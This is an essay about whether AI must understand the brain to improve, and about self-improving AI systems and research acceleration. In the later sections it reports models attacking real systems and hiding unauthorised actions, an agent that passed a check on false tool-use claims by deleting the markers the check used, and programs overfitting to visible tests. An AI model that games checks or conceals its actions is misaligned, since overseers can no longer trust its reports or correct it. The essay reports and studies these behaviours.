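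Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in images, have the clearest link to a particular discovery about the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to small parts of the scene, and that later layers respond to more complex features. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on their work in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's team trained a network of this type to read handwritten digits. But these networks use the same detectors at every position in the image, whereas Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 that their cells responded to regions that varied widely in size and layout.

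Ignoring that variation greatly reduced what the network had to learn. A single detector for patches of 5 by 5 pixels, reused across an image, needs 25 weights. Separate detectors for each of the 784 positions in an image 28 pixels square would need 19,600, and the network would have to learn to detect a vertical line separately at each position. Neuroscience supplied the layered design, and engineers improved on it for their purposes by departing from the biology. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the decades between the discovery and its use show how poorly the two fields were connected. Some of that delay also came from waiting for backpropagation and faster computers.

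Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, began with psychology more than with neuroscience. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike studied how animals learn to repeat actions that bring rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of animal conditioning in 1981, and in 1988 Sutton published temporal-difference learning, the method that made their approach work. In 1990 they used it to explain largely the same animal experiments they had started from. Those experiments alone had not led them to the method, which came from years of clarifying the engineering problem.

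The method corrects one prediction by means of a later one. If *V* is the reward a program expects from its present situation, *V*′ what it expects one step later, and *r* any reward it receives in between, its prediction error is

*r* + *V*′ − *V*

Most versions also count later rewards slightly less. Suppose a chess program rates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 40% after the next move. The error is −20 points, and if the program corrects a tenth of it, the earlier position's rating falls to 58% without waiting for the game to end.

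In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this formula. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then did not come, their activity dropped at the moment it was due. Zador and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that observations of animals' behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. They are right about behaviour, but the most famous neural evidence came nine years after the algorithm, and neuroscientists used the algorithm to make sense of it.

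Backpropagation offers the weakest support for the brain-first view. Paul Werbos developed it for neural networks, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made it widely known in 1986. The idea "wasn't directly based in neuroscience", according to Quanta Magazine. It is an application of calculus, and the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent, the training method that uses its results, in 1847. Neuroscientists doubt that brains could run backpropagation in its standard form, which requires error signals to travel backwards through exact copies of the forward connections. Nobody could have trained today's large networks without backpropagation or a method that does the same job.

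Researchers disagree most about the transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, computes how strongly each token in a passage relates to the others, then mixes their information in those proportions. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) describes this as emulating covert attention, the brain's ability to concentrate on something without looking straight at it, but Zador's 2023 paper calls the inspiration loose.

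Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist, thinks even the name is misleading. His laboratory has trained slices of brain tissue to predict the timing of flashes of light, according to The Transmitter (2025). His main objection, in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, is that transformers have no internal activity that continues from one moment to the next. They label each word with its position and process the whole passage together. If a user types "Wait 10 seconds before telling me the capital of Canada", the model cannot comply without help from another program. The attention operation also multiplies two sets of activity by each other, which he thinks would be awkward for real neurons.

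Buonomano has the stronger argument, and Zador's own earlier remarks support it. Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI" and bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. Two years later, Zador and colleagues nonetheless counted the transformer's attention mechanism among the major leaps that AI owes to neuroscience. Brains do allocate effort to whatever is relevant, but so do libraries and hospitals, and the idea is too general for engineers to have needed neuroscientists to discover it.

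| Part of today's AI | What research on brains or behaviour supplied | Kind of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons with adjustable weights | A simplified neuron, and the idea that learning changes connections | Borrowed |
| Convolutional networks | Layers that detect increasingly complex features | Borrowed, then changed in ways that contradict the biology |
| Reinforcement learning | Experiments on how animals learn from reward | Borrowed from psychology, then lent to neuroscience |
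| Backpropagation | Nothing direct | None |
| Transformer | The word "attention" and a very general idea | Loose analogy |

Among the smaller debts, Buonomano lists dropout, a technique that switches off random artificial neurons during training. It resembles the way real synapses often fail to transmit, but the resemblance doesn't show that AI researchers copied the brain. *The hardware is the software* (2023) similarly cautions that the people who first used several such ideas in AI may have drawn on neuroscience or may have reinvented the principle.

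A typical language model combines artificial neurons, backpropagation and the transformer, usually with some reinforcement learning at the end. The ideas it most clearly takes from neuroscience were published by 1949, when nobody had a theory of how the brain produces intelligence. Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain region by region played no part. We can't tell from history whether engineers would have invented neural networks if nobody had studied neurons. They might have, since statisticians also fit adjustable formulas to data, but it would probably have taken longer.

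### The Bitter Lesson and the case for NeuroAI

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, the methods that worked best were general ones that could use more and more computing, above all search and learning. In 1997 a program that searched huge numbers of positions beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced features that people had designed.

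He describes a pattern that repeats. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and pleases them. Progress then levels off, and someone overtakes them by using more computing power and less human knowledge. He concludes that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that people should build in only methods that let a machine find such contents itself.

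This is a serious argument against programming intelligence by hand but a weaker one against neuroscience, because most of the losing researchers in Sutton's examples relied on expert knowledge or on introspection, which he calls building in "how we think we think". Someone who studied brains to find a better learning rule would be looking for the kind of method he recommends. His own field, reinforcement learning, started from research on animals, and he treats convolution as one of the few things worth building into a vision system. The essay also describes only four cases, all of which general methods won, and does not count the general methods that used a lot of computing and failed.

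Zador and 26 co-authors, who included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, interpreted the same history in the opposite way in 2023. They argued that AI had drawn on neuroscience at important moments, had mostly stopped doing so, and would need to start again. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with worms and flies and go on to fish, rodents and primates.

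They chose animals because of an argument from Moravec. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and argued that it works only because it rests on much older skills of perceiving and moving. If he is right, most of the work of building human-level AI is matching what animals can do, and the last step to human reasoning should be comparatively small.

AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. By 2026, as Zador's group itself observed, it could pass the bar exam but could not clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. Machines evidently do not need an animal's skills before they can do advanced mathematics. Zador and colleagues could answer that the models took a shortcut by learning from people who had those skills, but that would still be a way to reach abstract reasoning without first building a machine with the skills of an animal.

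Their reply to the saying that engineers don't study birds to build better planes is more persuasive. They point out that pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that planes fly further and faster than birds but can't do everything a bird can. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through a dense forest and settle gently on a branch would be wise to watch how birds do it. That is a good reason for roboticists to study animals. But an intelligence explosion needs machines that are good at designing better machines, and a system might be able to do that without an animal's physical skills.

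Later writers mostly agree on the history but differ on what should happen next. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* reports that the flow of new ideas from brain science has diminished as developers race to use more chips and data, and recommends reviving it. Buonomano expects the fields to keep diverging and thinks AI may now have more to offer neuroscience than the reverse. Zador's group replied in 2026 that perceptrons, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and attention were all new ideas, not larger versions of old ones, and that the industry is betting almost everything on a single design.

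They are right that scale alone did not produce today's AI, because someone had to invent the transformer before anyone could enlarge it. Sutton would not deny this, since search and learning are ideas too. But their list is weaker evidence than it seems that the next useful idea will come from studying the brain, because it leaves out backpropagation.

### What the models can do, and what nobody can explain

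On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's model Claude. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, the most important unsolved problem in their field. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different checking programs.

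According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search for the proof, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Allen and Greaves had judged AI by programs that could only play chess, whereas a language model that also converses and writes software has now helped settle a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for 167 years.

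Nobody has a version of the Riemann proof that a person could read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". People know that the proof is valid but can't follow it, and they are in a similar position with the models.

Developers know a model's design, its training data and the rule that adjusted its weights, and they can look up any weight. This information is better than a connectome because it includes the exact strength of every connection and behaviour of every part. Buonomano observes that complete knowledge of ChatGPT's weights has not led to a deep understanding of how it works, and suggests that neuroscientists should expect no more from a complete map of a brain.

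Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained model. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people could interpret and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, had described a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

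Neither team had shown that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey gives urgency as the reason, since models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to find out why. The job is also getting harder in one way, because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Developers used to learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

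Researchers can see some of what goes on inside a model. A tool called the Jacobian lens picks out concepts that the model is representing partway through its calculation, even if they never appear in its answer. It averages slopes of the kind used in training over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the model's internal states into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Reading some of those steps is useful, but it falls far short of explaining how the weights produce them or predicting what a new round of training will do. Lindsey says his team still needs to work out the causes of misbehaviour and the effects of training.

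So the developers of these systems had no theory of how brains produce intelligence, and they do not have a theory of how their own models produce it either.

### Learning from what brains wrote

Language models became capable by learning from an enormous amount of text that people had written. They therefore rely on the output of human brains, although nobody had to understand those brains to use it. Supporters of the brain-first view can fairly object that this approach never bypassed the brain.

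The objection fails as a defence of Allen and Greaves, because a collection of human writing is not a scientific understanding of cognition. Training on text is closer to the copying view, except that it copies what people produced instead of the brains that produced it. The objection has more force as a claim about limits. If a model can only recombine what people have already worked out, it might match human experts and then stop improving, which would rule out an intelligence explosion.

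Games provide the clearest evidence against such a limit. The first version of AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned partly from records of human games. In 2017 the company built AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way and beat the best programs at both. Human examples were unnecessary in these games, and people's habits may even have held the earlier program back.

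Zador's group calls such programs a partial exception to AI's dependence on fixed datasets, but says they are usually limited to games and simulators. Unlike most other activities, a game has exact rules and a definite winner, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs and score all of it correctly.

Mathematics and programming come close, because a computer can often check an answer that it could not have supplied. Sarkar and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems, scoring it only on accuracy. Its results on a demanding American school competition rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 questions and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 questions, but on a harder competition they rose only from 11% to 13%. The model had already learned from human text, and people had written the problems, but no one showed it how to solve them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis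 goes further, because no person had written a solution for Claude to imitate.

Models also need far more data than people do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on a child's share of language, estimate that children encounter at most about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples, also needed far more practice than a person could get. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games, and AlphaGo Zero needed about 27 times as many to reach its level.

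These comparisons somewhat overstate people's advantage. Children also learn from seeing, touching and moving, which word counts leave out, and a language model learns dozens of languages and more facts than anyone could remember. Children also don't start from random weights. Zador and colleagues stressed in 2023 that evolution has left animals with most of the skills they need at birth, or the ability to acquire them quickly. Leo Kozachkov, a researcher at IBM, told Quanta Magazine that people in the field still debate whether to count those hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of the brain's training.

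Even so, a factor of 100,000 is too large to explain away entirely. It is the best reason to think that brains contain a learning method, or a starting point, that engineers would find useful, but it does not show that they need it. A wasteful method can still reach a high level where data are plentiful, or where a machine can practise and be scored by a reliable test that is easy to run. The objection from human data is strongest where neither condition holds. For example, few people have written down exactly how hard to tap an egg to crack it, and practising on real eggs is slow because a robot can break only one at a time.

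## Whether AI can go on improving without anyone understanding how

A machine that matched people at everything would not by itself be a singularity. Machines would have to keep improving past that point, and so far developers have improved them without being able to explain how they work. Someone who thinks a singularity requires understanding the brain could accept that trial and error might reach human level and still doubt that it would go further. I. J. Good expected machines to take over the design work at that stage, but he left open whether they, or anyone, would need to understand what they were building.

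### Methods that can be extended

Chalmers argues that the step from AI to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, depends on how people make AI in the first place. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. His argument runs as follows:

1. If there is AI, it will come from an extendible method.
2. If it comes from an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend that method.
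3. Extending the method will produce AI+.
4. So, unless something stops them, if there is AI there will soon be AI+.

The second and third steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Not every method qualifies. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once a copy behaves like the original, a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Engineers might run the copy faster, run many copies together, or modify it, and Chalmers thinks this could hasten AI+. But a theory of the brain would help them modify the copy for the better, because copying a brain brings them little closer to designing a better one.

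Chalmers finds learning and evolution more promising. If either process produced AI, people could improve the process or let it run longer. Experience with language models supports this so far, since developers have improved them with more data, more computing and better training methods, without a theory of what happens inside. Chalmers allows that the first step could fail if humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or if people happen to be able to build intelligence only up to their own level. He finds neither very plausible. Programs that learned Go and chess from self-play went well past the best human players, so the human level was not a barrier in those games at least.

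Chalmers also needs the proportionality thesis to get from AI+ to superintelligence. Under this thesis, a machine's ability to design intelligent machines grows in proportion to its own intelligence. The thesis fails if each gain in intelligence is half the last, as in his own counterexample, but gains could also shrink more slowly. Whether intelligence levels off, and where, depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

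| Gains in successive generations | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 100 times the starting level after 49 generations |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, each nine-tenths of the last | Never more than about 2.7 times the starting level |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, each half of the last | Never more than about 1.2 times the starting level |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, or 10% divided by the generation's number | No limit, but reaching 100 times takes about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> generations |

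The second row is the most worrying for Chalmers, because a researcher who saw gains of 10%, 9% and 8.1% might easily mistake them for steady progress. But Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and he suggests 100 as an example.

Chalmers adds that only abilities that help to build the next machine would grow explosively on their own. Other abilities would grow only to the extent that they correlate with those. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

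### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes usually break a program, which is largely why Yampolskiy found so little evolved software in 2018. Since then, researchers have replaced random mutation with a language model, whose changes are much more likely to produce a program that runs.

A person writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which automatically scores any candidate program. The system then gives a language model some of the better programs found so far and asks for a changed version. It runs the new program, the evaluator scores it, and programs that score well are stored for use in later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying variation and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. Many versions also keep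 separate populations, or reserve places for programs of different lengths and kinds, so that one early success does not take over the store. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes both techniques.

In 2023, Google DeepMind built FunSearch, the first well-known system of this kind, which evolved single short functions. Its more general 2025 system, AlphaEvolve, could change whole programs.

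| System | Task | Earlier best or standard method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Find the most points in an eight-dimensional grid, three values to a side, with no three in a line | 496 | 512 |
| FunSearch | Pack items into bins as they arrive | About 4% more bins than a theoretical minimum | 0.03% more, on the largest test |
| AlphaEvolve | Multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 |
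| AlphaEvolve | Assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Google's existing rule | Recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity |
| AlphaEvolve | Speed up a routine used in training Google's Gemini models | The engineers' version | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% |

The multiplication record had stood since 1969. The last row matters most here because AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to propose its changes, so a model helped to speed up the training of later models. But the gain was only 1%, and it did not make the trained model any more intelligent.

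Others soon matched several of these results. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a way to multiply the matrices in 48 steps without complex numbers. An open system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and could run on models that anyone can download, so the method evidently does not depend on one company's secrets.

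Such improvement does depend on people who can say what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Thompson had the same trouble with the score for his circuit. The experts had to learn a good deal about their problems to recognise a solution, though they did not have to know the solutions beforehand.

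### What selection adds to the model

A good result from such a system doesn't show that selection was responsible, because the language model might have written the same program if asked often enough. Researchers test this with an ablation, removing one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. When Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve's model the original program every time, instead of the best programs so far, its results were worse. But *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

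Both findings can be right, because selection may help on only some problems. To see what happens during a search, Pelleriti's team recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on 16 problems, six from mathematics and ten from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 rounds. The team then had a language model sort every change into nine kinds, and checked a sample of its labels against a person's.

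The models most often adjusted a number in the program, but other changes, such as restructuring the program, making it faster, or bringing in an outside library, raised the score more often. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Most rounds contributed nothing to the final result. Typically, only six changes separated the best program from the starting one in mathematics, and four in the programming contests.

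Thompson's circuit took thousands of generations of tiny changes. In a search that succeeds in four to six large steps, the language model instead generates well-informed guesses, and selection keeps the few that help. Most of the knowledge comes from the model, which learned it from human-written code and text. These systems are weak evidence that blind variation can produce intelligence, but much better evidence that a machine can go beyond what people already know without a theory of how anyone thinks.

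### Programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves the programs people give it, but an intelligence explosion needs a program that improves itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program of this kind, which he named the Gödel machine. It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will be beneficial.

Nobody has built a useful self-improving program that must prove each change will help before making it, because such proofs are practically impossible for complicated AI systems. Giving a programming assistant a new tool, for example, might improve its work or confuse it, depending on how it was trained. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proof with tests. Self-improving programs would have remained a theory if everyone had insisted on understanding each change first.

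The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring. The chosen agent receives a proposal for a new feature, based on records of its test attempts, and adds the feature to its own code. The new agent then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because its descendants may score well.

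After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long texts, and a step for reviewing one another's work. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system, and both did worse than the full one. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents could not improve the process of changing them. In the second, there was no archive, and each agent built on the latest version.

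The gain on SWE-bench is less impressive than it looks, because Zhang's team deliberately started from a very simple agent. In October 2024, Anthropic had reported 49% on the same test with the same model, using a small set of tools that its engineers had written, so the machine roughly equalled what people had already done by hand. Newer models have since overtaken both, and by the end of 2025 the best scored about 80%. That further gain came largely from training better models, whereas Zhang's team kept the model fixed, along with the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

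Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, by a group that again included Zhang, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and that its gains extend across different fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in which an agent is evaluated by all the descendants that come from it. This avoids relying on the assumption Zhang's team had made, that an agent that is better at coding tests will also be better at improving itself. This assumption also matters for the proportionality thesis, because an explosion would end if a more capable machine were no better at designing its successor.

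### How much of AI research AI does

Training a leading model takes far more computing power than evolving the tools around one, so the best evidence of AI improving AI comes from inside the companies that train these models. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power.

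The share of the work Claude does doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the 26% measures working time, and Claude does its share instantly but doesn't help with the rest. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because its own share takes time.

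METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the effect on progress more directly. From August to October 2026, a small team studied Anthropic's data on its released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team concluded Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

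The estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models, though even that would be a remarkable speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

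Doubling the pace of progress would require making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

She starts from the premise that a model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four while computing still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so the search for them must go three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the earlier progress, the search would have to go 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

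Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to

√(labour × computing for experiments)

Without extra computing power, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

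The company's staff informally estimated the figure at about 12. That agrees well with Cotra's estimate, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Cotra's use of a square root is also an assumption, and she describes the result as very uncertain.

The hardest part of research to hand over to AI may be deciding what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment in which Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score against the humans rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But choosing a good research programme is harder than choosing one good step, and a bad programme can contain many sensible steps.

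### Forecasts of fully automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast dates within a week of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI has multiplied the current pace of progress by 1.7. All of them now think that what they call a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if the humans were the best in the world. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

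They used several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
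| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the current speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods give similar dates, but this agreement is weaker support than it appears because all of them rely on recent data from Anthropic and most rely on METR's assessment. If the true speed-up is 1.2, all the dates will be wrong. The last method gives later dates when the forecasters also require it to match a smaller speed-up in May.

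The group's record gives reasons for caution in both directions. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. A model that gave the present such low odds may not be much better at predicting 2027. But the group's scenario *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

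### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) thinks people should not expect such growth to last. He is willing to assume that machines will reach human-level intelligence, but he doubts that they will then improve at an accelerating rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

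One of Thorstad's four more specific objections is that good ideas become harder to find, because people find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Keeping up the growth in the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that using machines as the researchers would not solve this, because the easy ideas would still be gone.

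A single bottleneck can also slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a task becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the task gets only ten times faster. Physical limits are another constraint, since chips need energy and factories, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last objection is that performance grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

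This last objection depends on the scale, a problem Chalmers had noted in his own argument. For any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is another, such as its logarithm, on which it does not. Players' ratings in chess and Go are already logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that had grown exponentially. METR has since produced one, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by how long people take to do them. According to The Next Web, that length is doubling about every four months, down from every seven. But companies also increased their spending enormously over the same period, so the trend is weak evidence of what would happen if spending stopped growing.

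Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing much, though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is not evidence about later growth. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. METR's finding shares the first weakness, because it covers one company over about a year.

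But an explosion is still possible when ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty doesn't grow faster than the ability to deal with it. Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities also doubles the research labour that AI supplies, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If the computing available for experiments doubles as well, research goes twice as fast after each doubling. If the computing stays fixed, Cotra's square root implies that research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. The table gives the length of the first three doublings in months.

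| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Computing for experiments doubles too | Computing stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 12, 7, 4 | 12, 10, 9 |
| 1.7 times as much | 12, 10, 9 | 12, 14, 17 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 19 | 12, 21, 38 |

Ideas get harder to find in all six cases in the table, yet progress speeds up in three of them. Thorstad's evidence from drugs and transistors shows that ideas get harder to find, but not which of the six cases fits AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would be good evidence against Thorstad if Anthropic had not redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

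Thorstad also sets a high standard for what counts as an explosion. He considers intelligence doubling every two years too slow, since a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, so this would easily qualify for him. Thorstad makes a good case against expecting machines to become superintelligent within days, but a much weaker one against a singularity that takes a few decades.

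### Improvement where no test exists

All of this improvement depends on telling better results from worse ones. A proof checker can verify a proof that nobody understands, and a timer can show that a program runs faster even if nobody knows why. There is no such test for whether a law is just or a ten-year research plan is wise. As Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Progress on tasks with clear answers could carry over to messier ones, but someone would need a way to check whether it had.

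Even when tests exist, they can mislead. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs that their searches had developed for programming contests, this time using the contests' hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning they had adapted to the visible test in ways that did not help on the hidden one. On one contest, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden test while another lost 1,610, although both had improved on the visible test.

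Zhang's team saw something similar in a separate experiment, when they asked the machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. The team found out because they could read the agent's code and follow its history. Nobody can read a language model's weights in the same way, so an equivalent change made by training would be much harder to notice.

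A lack of understanding would therefore not stop AI from improving where a reliable test exists, but it would make the improvement harder to direct. People would get whatever the test rewards and might not know how that differs from what they wanted. Anthropic has described a scenario in which models build their successors without people and keep getting more capable. As quoted by The Decoder, the company warns that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model's aims depart from its developers', could then become "more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

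Improvement could still stall if tests could no longer measure progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models are better than the people who set the problems, people need models to write the tests and judge the answers, as Anthropic already does when estimating Claude's share of its research. If the judging models make the same mistakes as the models they judge, scores can keep rising after progress has stopped. Preventing that would require some understanding, but mostly of the models and the tests, because even a complete theory of the human brain would not show whether a model's answer was right.
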